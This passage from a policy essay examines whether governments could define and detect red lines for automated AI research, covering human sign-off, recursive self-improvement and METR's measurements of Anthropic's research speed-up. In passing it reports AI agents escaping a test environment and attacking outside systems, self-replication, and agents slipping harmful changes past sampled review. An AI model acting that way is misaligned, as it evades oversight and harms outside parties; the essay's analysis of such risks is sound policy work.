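Suppose a laboratory does have a person sign off every change. An engineer there needs half an hour to review one properly, so she can review 16 in an eight-hour day. When her agents produce 16 changes a day, she reads them all. When they produce 32 she can read half, and when they produce 160 she can read a tenth. If she keeps signing every change, the laboratory's records show 100% human approval throughout, while the share she has reviewed falls from 100% to 10%. The sign-off requirement was supposed to put a clear break in a gradual process, but it doesn't, because human review can decline little by little while every change is still signed.

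A reviewer could read a random sample of the changes, as auditors do. If she reads one change in ten and an agent slips in a single harmful one, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. If the agent needs 20 harmful changes to succeed, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore fairly good at catching persistent misconduct but likely to miss a single decisive change. It fails in both cases if the changes have become too difficult for her to follow, even with more time.

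Clymer and colleagues start from the Beijing line and observe that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". They don't define meaningful approval, but one of their recommendations comes about as close as anyone has. They recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and how people know the systems are safe. Under this recommendation, knowing the facts isn't enough, and developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

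By this standard, the engineer doesn't have to understand all 160 changes. If five affect the training data or the safety tests, she can review those five in two and a half hours. But someone has to identify those five first. If an agent does it, the laboratory needs a compelling reason to trust it, and a rival government would have to accept that reason too.

AI agents at real laboratories already make far more decisions than people could review. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken about 17,000 people working full time for a month. Most of these decisions were presumably too trivial to need human review, so the lack of it isn't negligence. But people can approve only a selection or a summary, and AI systems choose most of what goes into it.

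National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most rules for governing AI assume a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,200 agents escaped from a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems. The developer didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The article suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which has long required firms to name a supervisor for each automated system. This would ensure that somebody was responsible, which is useful to a court, but a rival state would care more about whether the supervisor could have stopped such an attack.

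Even if humans reliably approved every step, a rival state trying to deter the project would be only partly reassured. The scientists in Beijing were worried about AI escaping human control, but a rival state also fears that the other government will keep control of its AI and use it against them. If a president explicitly approved each new generation of AI and assigned a thousand engineers to assist, the project would comply fully with the Beijing wording, and the rival might still be conquered.

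No laboratory is known to have crossed this line by letting AI produce and adopt a whole new model without approval. Whether any has crossed it with smaller improvements depends on how much scrutiny approval requires. The same Beijing sentence also forbids unapproved copying, and Clymer and colleagues cite a December 2024 paper from Fudan University called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. No government is publicly known to have treated that claim as a breach.

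A foreign state could learn how a laboratory handles approvals only from the laboratory's records or staff, and it might learn too late. A laboratory would probably stop requiring a human signature only after the signature had stopped affecting decisions, possibly long after.

### AI builds its successor

Dean Ball separates two kinds of recursion in a November 2026 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Railways carried the rails and equipment for building more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology can "autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". Ball thinks no technology has ever done this.

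Ball works at OpenAI, although he writes that the views are his own. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and benefits if people see its present work as the latest case of something ironsmiths did. But Ball also supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, "not just in name but in actual fact". His reading of the evidence also matches that of Sarma and colleagues, who don't work for an AI company. They found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

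Ball judges which kind of recursion is under way by who specifies the tasks. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify the tasks, based on goals that managers and executives have set. He sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion and almost none for strong recursion.

This is a difference in kind, and it separates AI research from what customers do more cleanly than code or task length can. A bank doesn't use coding agents to plan the next language model. Companies recognise the distinction too. Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it hasn't reached that point yet. Its co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that a system capable of this will exist by the end of 2028, so the line may still be a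 couple of years away.

Many cases fall between the two kinds, however. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an article from The Economist, lists the specialists that a laboratory would have to replace. Some work on theory, others turn it into code, systems engineers scale up small models, other staff look for new training data, and safety teams check the result. AI won't take over all of these jobs at once. According to the article, it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. If AI did everything else and one person still handled those negotiations, the laboratory would not strictly have crossed the line, though its rivals would hardly care about the difference.

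Planning can also pass to AI gradually. An AI system might choose the next experiment this year, plan a month of research next year, and later design the whole model. At some point people would stop setting goals and start approving goals that the AI had proposed, much like the engineer who signs off, but at a higher level.

Two laboratories could each have thousands of agents carrying out a plan for the next model. In one, a committee of researchers decides what the model should do and how to build it. In the other, an AI model writes the plan and the committee approves it with little scrutiny. If both laboratories use the same chips and the same amount of electricity, employ the same people and release new models at the same intervals, an outsider couldn't tell them apart from satellite images or by testing their products.

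A spy inside the laboratory might learn whether a person or an AI writes the research plan, since people talk about who makes the decisions where they work. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. A foreign intelligence service that compromised an agent might also learn who was setting its tasks. The difference is therefore detectable in principle, but only through the kind of penetration that a laboratory would try hardest to prevent, and probably not with enough certainty to justify an attack on a nuclear power.

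Companies' public statements are little help, because some count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement (RSI) and others count only the fully autonomous kind, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Computer scientist John Thickstun told CityNews that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. *2027*, a blog post by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He explained that researchers and models were creating the next versions together, which is weak recursion in Ball's terms, but a nervous government could take the same remark as an admission of RSI.

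In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the US-based Institute for Security and Technology also asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question may be easier to act on, because a regulator can gradually require more safeguards as autonomy increases, whereas a state that threatens sabotage eventually has to decide whether to attack.

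The institute announced its programme on the subject in August 2026, in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as its partner. The programme's team writes on its page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, that there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight "but no consensus on what that should look like". Two rival governments would start with much less than this team, which can invite developers to a meeting and ask them how they work.

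The line also leaves out some of the danger. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and significantly raise the risks in fields such as cryptography and chemical design. He doesn't think this justifies a ban, because the same abilities have great benefits. But a rival that fears an AI system able to break its codes will fear it whether or not people planned the system's development.

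If a deterrer learned that AI had begun to plan its successor, it might have the length of a training run to act, often three months or more. If the deterrer found out only when the successor was finished, it would be one generation late. The next successor might follow soon, since Anthropic completed its three unreleased models within about four months.

### A fleet of agents doing fully automated research

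Hendrycks's example of a red line, thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, specifies the number of AIs as well as how automated the research is. When he proposed it, the number seemed to help define the line, since no laboratory was known to have thousands of agents on its research. But Raj reports that Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform in August 2026, and that none of the research it measured was fully autonomous. A laboratory can therefore have ten times the forbidden number of agents without crossing the line, so the line depends entirely on what counts as "fully" automated.

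A deterrer could choose a larger number, such as a million agents, because one leading developer's computers might eventually support the equivalent of millions of expert researchers. Anthropic's fleet would reach a million after about five doublings. But agents are harder to count than physical objects such as missiles. An agent that hands parts of its task to a hundred others could count as one agent or as 101, and a company could reduce the count by giving each agent more to do. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish a company's research agents from those working for paying customers, which may run on the same models in the same data centres.

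Size is still useful for ruling projects out. A university group with a few hundred chips can't run tens of thousands of capable agents. Excluding such groups would help a deterrer's intelligence service considerably by leaving it only a handful of laboratories to watch, but the service couldn't tell from size which of them had crossed the line.

Drawing the line at "fully" automated research makes sense if people are the slowest part of the work, because removing the last of them could speed up research enormously. But if the last ten people only sign what the agents send them, removing them crosses the same line and changes almost nothing. A company with 30,000 agents could also comply by keeping ten supervisors on the payroll indefinitely, at a trivial cost, and truthfully say that its research wasn't fully automated.

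Clymer and colleagues' second threshold avoids this loophole. Agents cross it if they can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and no more help than "a handful of people with generic technical skills" could give. A laboratory couldn't stay below the threshold just by having ten supervisors approve everything the agents produce. The paper defines catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, which is much closer to what a rival fears than a count of agents.

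Nobody can observe it until it happens, either, because it describes what agents could do if somebody let them. Clymer and colleagues decline to propose a metric for it. They expect that developers would notice if self-improvement levelled off, but might not know whether a gradual upward trend would last. If the developer can't tell, a foreign government probably can't either. If that government waits until the fleet is clearly fully automatic, it will have to act in whatever remains of the months that Hendrycks expects the recursion to last.

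Task length is the only one of the five lines that a rival can measure for itself, and only for models it can access. The development of a successor is the line that has most clearly not yet been crossed, but a rival would need a source inside the laboratory to detect it.

| Line | Has a laboratory crossed it? | Distinct from commercial use? | Can a foreign state detect it? | Does it track the danger? | Time left to act |
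|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Yes | No | Mainly from companies' own figures | Poorly | Too late to deter |
| Agents finish month-long tasks alone | Probably not | No | Yes for released models, late for internal ones | Partly | Probably some, if the deterrer can test the best models |
| AI improves AI without approval | Not for whole models, arguably for small changes | Only if limited to frontier systems | Only from inside | Loss of control, but not a rival's dominance | Little, if the signature outlasts real review |
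| AI builds its successor | No known case | Yes | Only from inside | Well, but it misses gains made under human direction | About one training run, if detected at the start |
| A fleet does fully automated research | Size yes, full automation no | Only in the word "fully" | Size roughly, full automation only from inside | Well if people are the bottleneck, otherwise poorly | Months at best |

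## Lines defined by how much research speeds up

A government could define its line by how fast AI improves rather than by who directs the research, so that a laboratory couldn't evade it by keeping a few token supervisors. It might tell a rival that no laboratory's AI may improve more than twice as fast as it used to. Such a limit can apply even if progress speeds up gradually, just as a car that accelerates smoothly past a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is still speeding.

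To use a limit on how much AI research speeds up, developers must be able to measure the speedup and enforcers must be able to check it, much as drivers rely on speedometers and police on radar. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set such limits, but only to decide when they need stronger precautions of their own. Anthropic approached its limit during 2026, and the arguments that followed show how well the speedup can be measured.

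### Twice as fast, or five times

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

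The careers and AI-risk nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes this speedup as two years of progress in one. By the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models hard to steal, even for the world's best-resourced hackers, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with the help they had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a research agent with superhuman ability or a model that produced a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. At that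 level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The size of the speedup determines how quickly the leading laboratory pulls away from a rival state. If the rival keeps improving at the old pace, a laboratory that doubles its pace extends its lead by a year of the rival's progress every year, while one that goes 1.3 times as fast needs more than three years to gain as much.

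| Speed-up over the old pace | Time for the lead to grow by one year of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.4 | 2 years 6 months |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 6 months |
| 5 | 3 months |

A government looking at these figures might tolerate a 1.4x speedup and be alarmed by a 5x one. It would have no strong reason to draw the line at 2x rather than 1.8x or 2.5x, except that 2x is easier to remember.

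### How Anthropic came to its threshold

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

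In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore accurate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any method of measuring AI progress can detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

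The published estimates rose through the autumn. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes a new model's tests. Its estimate was about 1.7 in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's was about 1.9 in November. Some of this rise came from better data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

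Meanwhile Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of the threshold. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates that filing to 2 November. METR published its assessment three days later. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours then reported that Anthropic had said the same in a further filing, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company added only that it was evaluating the implications.

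Anthropic went from "less than 2" to "crossed" in about three months, and nobody can name the week it happened. The definition also counts expected progress. A foreign government might measure a laboratory's released models, but it can't measure what the laboratory expects of the next one.

### What METR measured

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not give METR unrestricted access to its systems or to the unreleased models.

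The part of the analysis that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

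METR then looked for the cause. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not started growing faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate.

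The 80% figure makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic has met its second condition. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. That meets the condition only if AI has to explain most of a doubling rather than all of it. Two governments could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about this in good faith.

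### Four ways to get a different number

METR's calculation resembles the procedure that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* for thresholds on automated research. An evaluator measures AI progress, works out a baseline trend, and checks whether a new model breaks it. They want companies to use the same procedure and minimum threshold so that outsiders can compare them, and they think such a minimum would cover the language used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The evaluator still has to make a choice at each step, and the dispute over METR's findings shows how much those choices matter.

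Measured progress depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ, and Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the higher end. Todd would watch Anthropic's because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop. A government that wanted to play down its laboratories' progress could choose Epoch's.

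Most such tests also have answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that developers train their models on this kind of task, so the scores may not reflect other abilities that research requires. METR accepts that the index could exaggerate the real improvement. The index could also miss some improvement, as METR notes that scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

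The baseline matters as much. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an index rose by 10 points a year then and rises by 20 now, the speed-up is 2. If the baseline is instead the fastest sustained rate, and that was 12.5 points a year in some earlier period, the speed-up is only 1.6. Including models from other laboratories reduces METR's figure to 1.4, according to Lorica. One explanation METR gives is that Anthropic was merely catching up. That would matter a great deal to a rival state, which has less to fear from a company catching up with its competitors than from one pulling ahead of them all.

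The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a single jump in ability can be mistaken for a faster trend, which 80,000 Hours considers the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs tend to bring one-time jumps. Suppose an index gains 10 points a year and one big run adds another 10. Progress appears to double in speed that year, but the index gains only 10 points the next. After allowing for such a jump, Ord estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

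Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that wasn't redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The unreleased models also count against Ord's reading. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that one can argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says the later internal models continue the steeper line. 80,000 Hours says almost all of METR's variations on the analysis still gave a figure of around two, although Lorica gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9.

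A one-time jump is also a problem for the proposed procedure, because it can at first be mistaken for a faster pace. Suppose the same index rises 10 points a year and any one model can land 3 points off the trend by chance. If the pace doubles overnight, new models will exceed that margin within four months. If the pace climbs evenly from 10 to 20 points a year over two years, they will exceed it after about 13 months, when progress is roughly one and a half times as fast as before. The procedure can therefore give early warning of a gradual acceleration, before the pace has doubled. But a single jump of 4 points would also exceed the margin, and only later models could show whether the pace had changed.

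The last dispute is about computing power. Two researchers at rival companies, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, were sceptical of the findings. Critics complained that the redactions left too little to check, or that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on computers, which was growing even faster. METR had ruled out the computing power used for training as the cause, but Dean Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that other computing matters too. Laboratories also use computing power to run the agents that write code, design experiments and produce training data, and they have expanded this use enormously since METR's baseline period.

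METR and Ball may be describing the same thing. An AI system that does research is a model plus the computers that run it, and a company that rents twice as many computers for its agents gets more automated research. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI or computing power caused the acceleration, and much of the time both probably did. A rival would be just as worried by an acceleration that came from spending more money. A deterrer might do better to define its line by speed alone, although that line would also forbid a rival to accelerate by building more data centres.

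### Doubling what?

Even an exact figure would have to specify what it measures, because a laboratory can double its progress only if AI much more than doubles the speed of its researchers. Cotra explains that models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

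Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of each. Tripling that progress with the same computers then takes nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

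In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. A spy who obtained the polls could report that Anthropic's research had sped up twelvefold, while a colleague who read METR's assessment could report that it had doubled in the same month. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. A threat based on a speedup number would invite this confusion unless it specified what the number measured.

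### What a rival government could find out

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, at the company's invitation, and its estimate of the speedup still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, with the threshold inside that range. At 1.3 times, a rival working at the old pace would take more than three years to fall another year behind. At 3 times, it would take six months. A foreign government working from released models would probably get a wider range. It would also lack the evidence against Ord's reading, which came from models that only Anthropic and METR had.

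Public data on the industry as a whole have the same weakness. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capabilities for acceleration. On three of them, the best fit was a separate trend for models that write out their reasoning, perhaps two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well on any single measure, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate. The fourth measure showed no sign of acceleration.

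Measuring a rate of progress also takes longer than photographing a missile silo, because it requires a series of models. METR dates the change of pace to around October 2025 but published its figure in November 2026. By its own best estimate, Anthropic had by then gained about a year on any rival still moving at the old pace, and the public had had no independent figure. OpenAI's Critical level requires the fivefold pace to last several months, which creates a similar delay. Three months at that pace yield 15 months of progress, so the laboratory would be a year further ahead before anyone could confirm that it had crossed the line.

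Some sources are better than satellite images. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share-offering filing, so a foreign analyst has more reason to trust the words "may imminently meet" in one than a press release. Private companies and state laboratories make no such filings. Evaluators may also publish more in future. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, including some on model architecture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement in November with METR and three other organisations.

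The redactions will be hard to remove, because the details Anthropic withheld from other developers are also the ones a rival government would most need to check a claim that a laboratory was still below the line. A state could prove its restraint only by disclosing information that would help its rival catch up, and the rival might find that information more useful than the proof.

### Safeguards and sabotage

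A company can use a rough threshold because its mistakes do little harm. If Anthropic tightens its security six months before it has to, it has only spent some money on protection that it would soon have needed anyway. METR's judgement that the July models had "plausibly" crossed the line is enough to justify that. OpenAI took a similar approach when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for a different danger, cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating called for stronger safeguards.

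A state that threatens sabotage needs much better evidence. METR's range extends from 35% below its best estimate to 50% above. If the uncertainty stays proportionally that large, the best estimate would have to reach about 3 before the whole range lay above 2. A cautious state with a line at 2 would therefore wait until the estimate reached about 3 to act, and its rival could work this out and treat 3 as the real limit. Even if the state knew the speed for certain, it still wouldn't know whether the rival was heading for dominance, since a narrow spurt on checkable tasks can double the rate for a while and then end.

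For now, the companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. KSL reports that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety. In September, OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of what counts as good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Two governments would need at least such standards, including an agreed index and baseline, before they could use a number as a red line.

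They would also have to consider how much a laboratory loses by stopping. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, concludes that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A high speed-up also impresses investors at present, but under a threat of sabotage the company would have a strong reason to report a low one. It could lower its estimate from 2 to 1.4 just by adopting one of the methods that its critics already prefer.

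If Beijing had announced in the summer of 2026 that it would sabotage any American laboratory whose rate of progress doubled, it would have faced a company that reported "less than 2" in August and admitted to a crossing by November. Beijing would then have had to attack over a change that was already a year old or let the crossing pass. It could still have picked a higher number, such as three or five, which no best estimate has yet reached. A deterrer that draws its line by speed can always raise the number, and a rival that has seen it do so once has good reason to expect it to do so again.

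## Replies that do without a precise point on the path

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not depend on precise lines announced in advance. They see such a line as only one way to shape a rival's expectations, and think states can also use deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. With ambiguity, a deterrer would not have to choose between a concrete line that misses the danger and an abstract one that nobody can measure.

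### Vague lines and the power grid

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce duties to act "reasonably" without a list of what is reasonable. Tax law mostly does without such words, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it particularly fragile, presumably because people can follow the wording of precise rules while defeating their purpose.

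A vague line is harder to evade for the same reason. A laboratory can comply with a ban on "fully" automated research by keeping ten supervisors, but it can't be sure that ten supervisors would satisfy a rival that has only warned against "destabilising" research. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, however, that a threat to act when "AGI" is reached would be too vague to guide anyone.

The legal example shows that a vague standard can govern something gradual. Speed is a matter of degree, but a court can still decide that someone drove unreasonably fast in fog. However, the judge belongs to neither side, can compare earlier cases, and often has a crash to examine. A government trying to deter another would judge its own case, with no precedents and no event like a crash. Both governments know the same night when a power grid fails, but a foreign government sees nothing when a laboratory lets its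 agents choose one more experiment, and even the laboratory's staff may not remember the date they allowed it.

A state also gives up far more by staying well clear of the line in AI research. In peacetime it loses little by never attacking a rival's grid, so it has no reason to learn how much damage it could get away with. Keeping the same distance from automated research would mean giving up tools that its companies use all day, so it will want to go as far as it safely can.

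Suppose a rival expects sabotage at one of the next 20 steps, each equally likely. It would lose 100 if sabotaged and gains 8 from each step. The first step carries a 5% risk, an expected loss of 5, so the rival takes it. Each step that passes without an attack leaves fewer places where the line could be, so the risk of the next one rises. At the ninth step the expected loss reaches 8.3, and the rival stops, even though nobody has told it where the line is. The last column shows the risk if the rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is a bluff.

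| Next step | Risk if a line certainly exists | Risk if the threat may be a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 4.8% |

If the threat might be a bluff, each unpunished step makes a bluff look more likely, which nearly cancels the rising risk of punishment. The expected loss never reaches 5, so the rival takes all 20 steps. Ambiguity about where the line lies can therefore deter a rival on a smooth path, but it fails if the rival doubts that a line exists. Rivals may also doubt that Washington would use nuclear weapons over a blackout, but they gain so little from causing one that a small risk deters them.

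Gradual automation makes this doubt hard to remove, because a deterrer often has good reason to wait for one more step, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is being patient or bluffing.

### Pressure that rises with automation

Hendrycks and Khoja would remove the doubt by having states respond early and mildly, then more severely if the rival carries on. States would keep discussing how they would react to specific developments. If the talks fail, the rival would learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line.

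This works well against salami slicing because each response can be as small as the step that prompts it. In the earlier example, each step raised the probability of a loss of 100 by two percentage points, and an attack that meant a loss of 20 for the deterrer made no sense as a reply to any one step. Suppose a minor cyber operation means a loss of only 0.5 for the deterrer and has an even chance of undoing the latest step. It prevents a loss of 1 on average, so it is worth doing at the first step and at every later one. The rival then loses something each time it advances, and can't count on a long period of unpunished progress before the serious threat applies.

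Hendrycks and Khoja see two further benefits. A rival that wants to continue has to spend money on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. And if it continues despite mild sabotage and refuses to negotiate, other states learn a good deal about its intentions before they consider drastic action.

Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has also argued for adjustable responses, though without sabotage. CICIR has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. According to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report from September 2026, Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would rather adjust the level of response as the risk changes than set an abstract red line. He wants China and the United States to agree first on terms, including how much autonomy counts as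 dangerous and when a growing risk is reason to slow or stop training.

Such talks could prevent some mistakes with little effort. When Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a Chinese analyst could easily have thought the company was handing control to its AI. An American official could have explained that people still supervise that work, but this would have helped only if the analyst believed it.

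Sabotage is more of a problem. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, both sides kept sabotaging each other's projects without stopping them. If sabotage slows a laboratory by 20% while automation doubles its pace, the laboratory still moves 1.6 times as fast as before. Once disruption is routine, the rival can't infer from another failed training run that it has crossed a line. The deterrer has to escalate just to be noticed, and the rival will probably be doing the same to the deterrer's laboratories.

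The target of a warning also needs to know who sent it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the target can't tell who did it. That may be true, since a laboratory is less likely to start projects it expects to fail, whatever the cause. But the laboratory can't learn from anonymous sabotage which research it is meant to stop. When tensions are high, it could also mistake a fault like the debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs for a foreign attack, or record a foreign attack as a fault. The deterring state could claim responsibility, but it would then have openly attacked a company in a nuclear-armed state.

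AI agents create another way to misread events. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if agents like those that escaped from OpenAI got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. A state that had been practising graded sabotage would find it even harder to convince the other side.

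Graded responses also leave the deterrer with the hardest decision, which is when to move from annoying its rival to trying to stop it. A smooth path still has no obvious point for that move. By then, though, the deterrer would at least have learned something about the rival, and its earlier mistakes would have done little harm.

### Counting chips instead of judging research

MIRI suggests drawing the line at the production of advanced chips, or at the concentration in data centres of the computing power that frontier AI requires, rather than trying to judge the research. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in TIME in 2023, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

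A foreign state can see computing hardware far more easily than research automation, and it can monitor data centre construction without finding out whether a person or an agent wrote the research plan. Hendrycks and Khoja, who disagree with MIRI about much else, observe that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

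Unlike delegated research tasks, physical inputs also add up to a total. A rival can install chips in batches too small to provoke anyone, but ten batches of 5,000 still make 50,000 chips, whether or not the deterrer noticed each batch.

A deterrer doesn't need a natural break if it limits something countable. Schelling observed that rivals at war can settle on a river or a parallel as a limit, even if it has no military merit, because each expects the other to recognise it. A cap of 100,000 chips could hold in the same way, provided both governments could count the chips and expected consequences for exceeding the cap. Uranium enrichment is also a gradual process, yet the 2015 agreement with Iran capped it at 3.67%, which inspectors could check.

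A cap low enough to prevent automated research would also restrict everything else that needs the computers, including a large amount of lawful AI development. The same chips can train a model, run a bank's customer service, search for new drugs or do automated research. MIRI accepts that its line would delay some of AI's other benefits, which MAIM was meant to avoid. IFP similarly objects that a recent American proposal to ban AI data centres would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new AI resources to solve other problems.

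A fixed cap would also weaken with time. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled every year. If that continues, the same computers will do nine times as much AI work after two years. To hold the amount of work constant, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds a year and switch off data centres that were legal when they opened. Otherwise, research automation would keep advancing gradually in data centres that never grew. A fixed cap would still slow it, because automated researchers need computers for their experiments too.

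Beijing would also have to believe the cap was not an American attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials "naturally" view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap" (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips. In November 2026, days before a summit between the two presidents, it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres in third countries, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Unlike these restrictions, a mutual cap would also require American data centres to stop growing.

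### Inspection before the line

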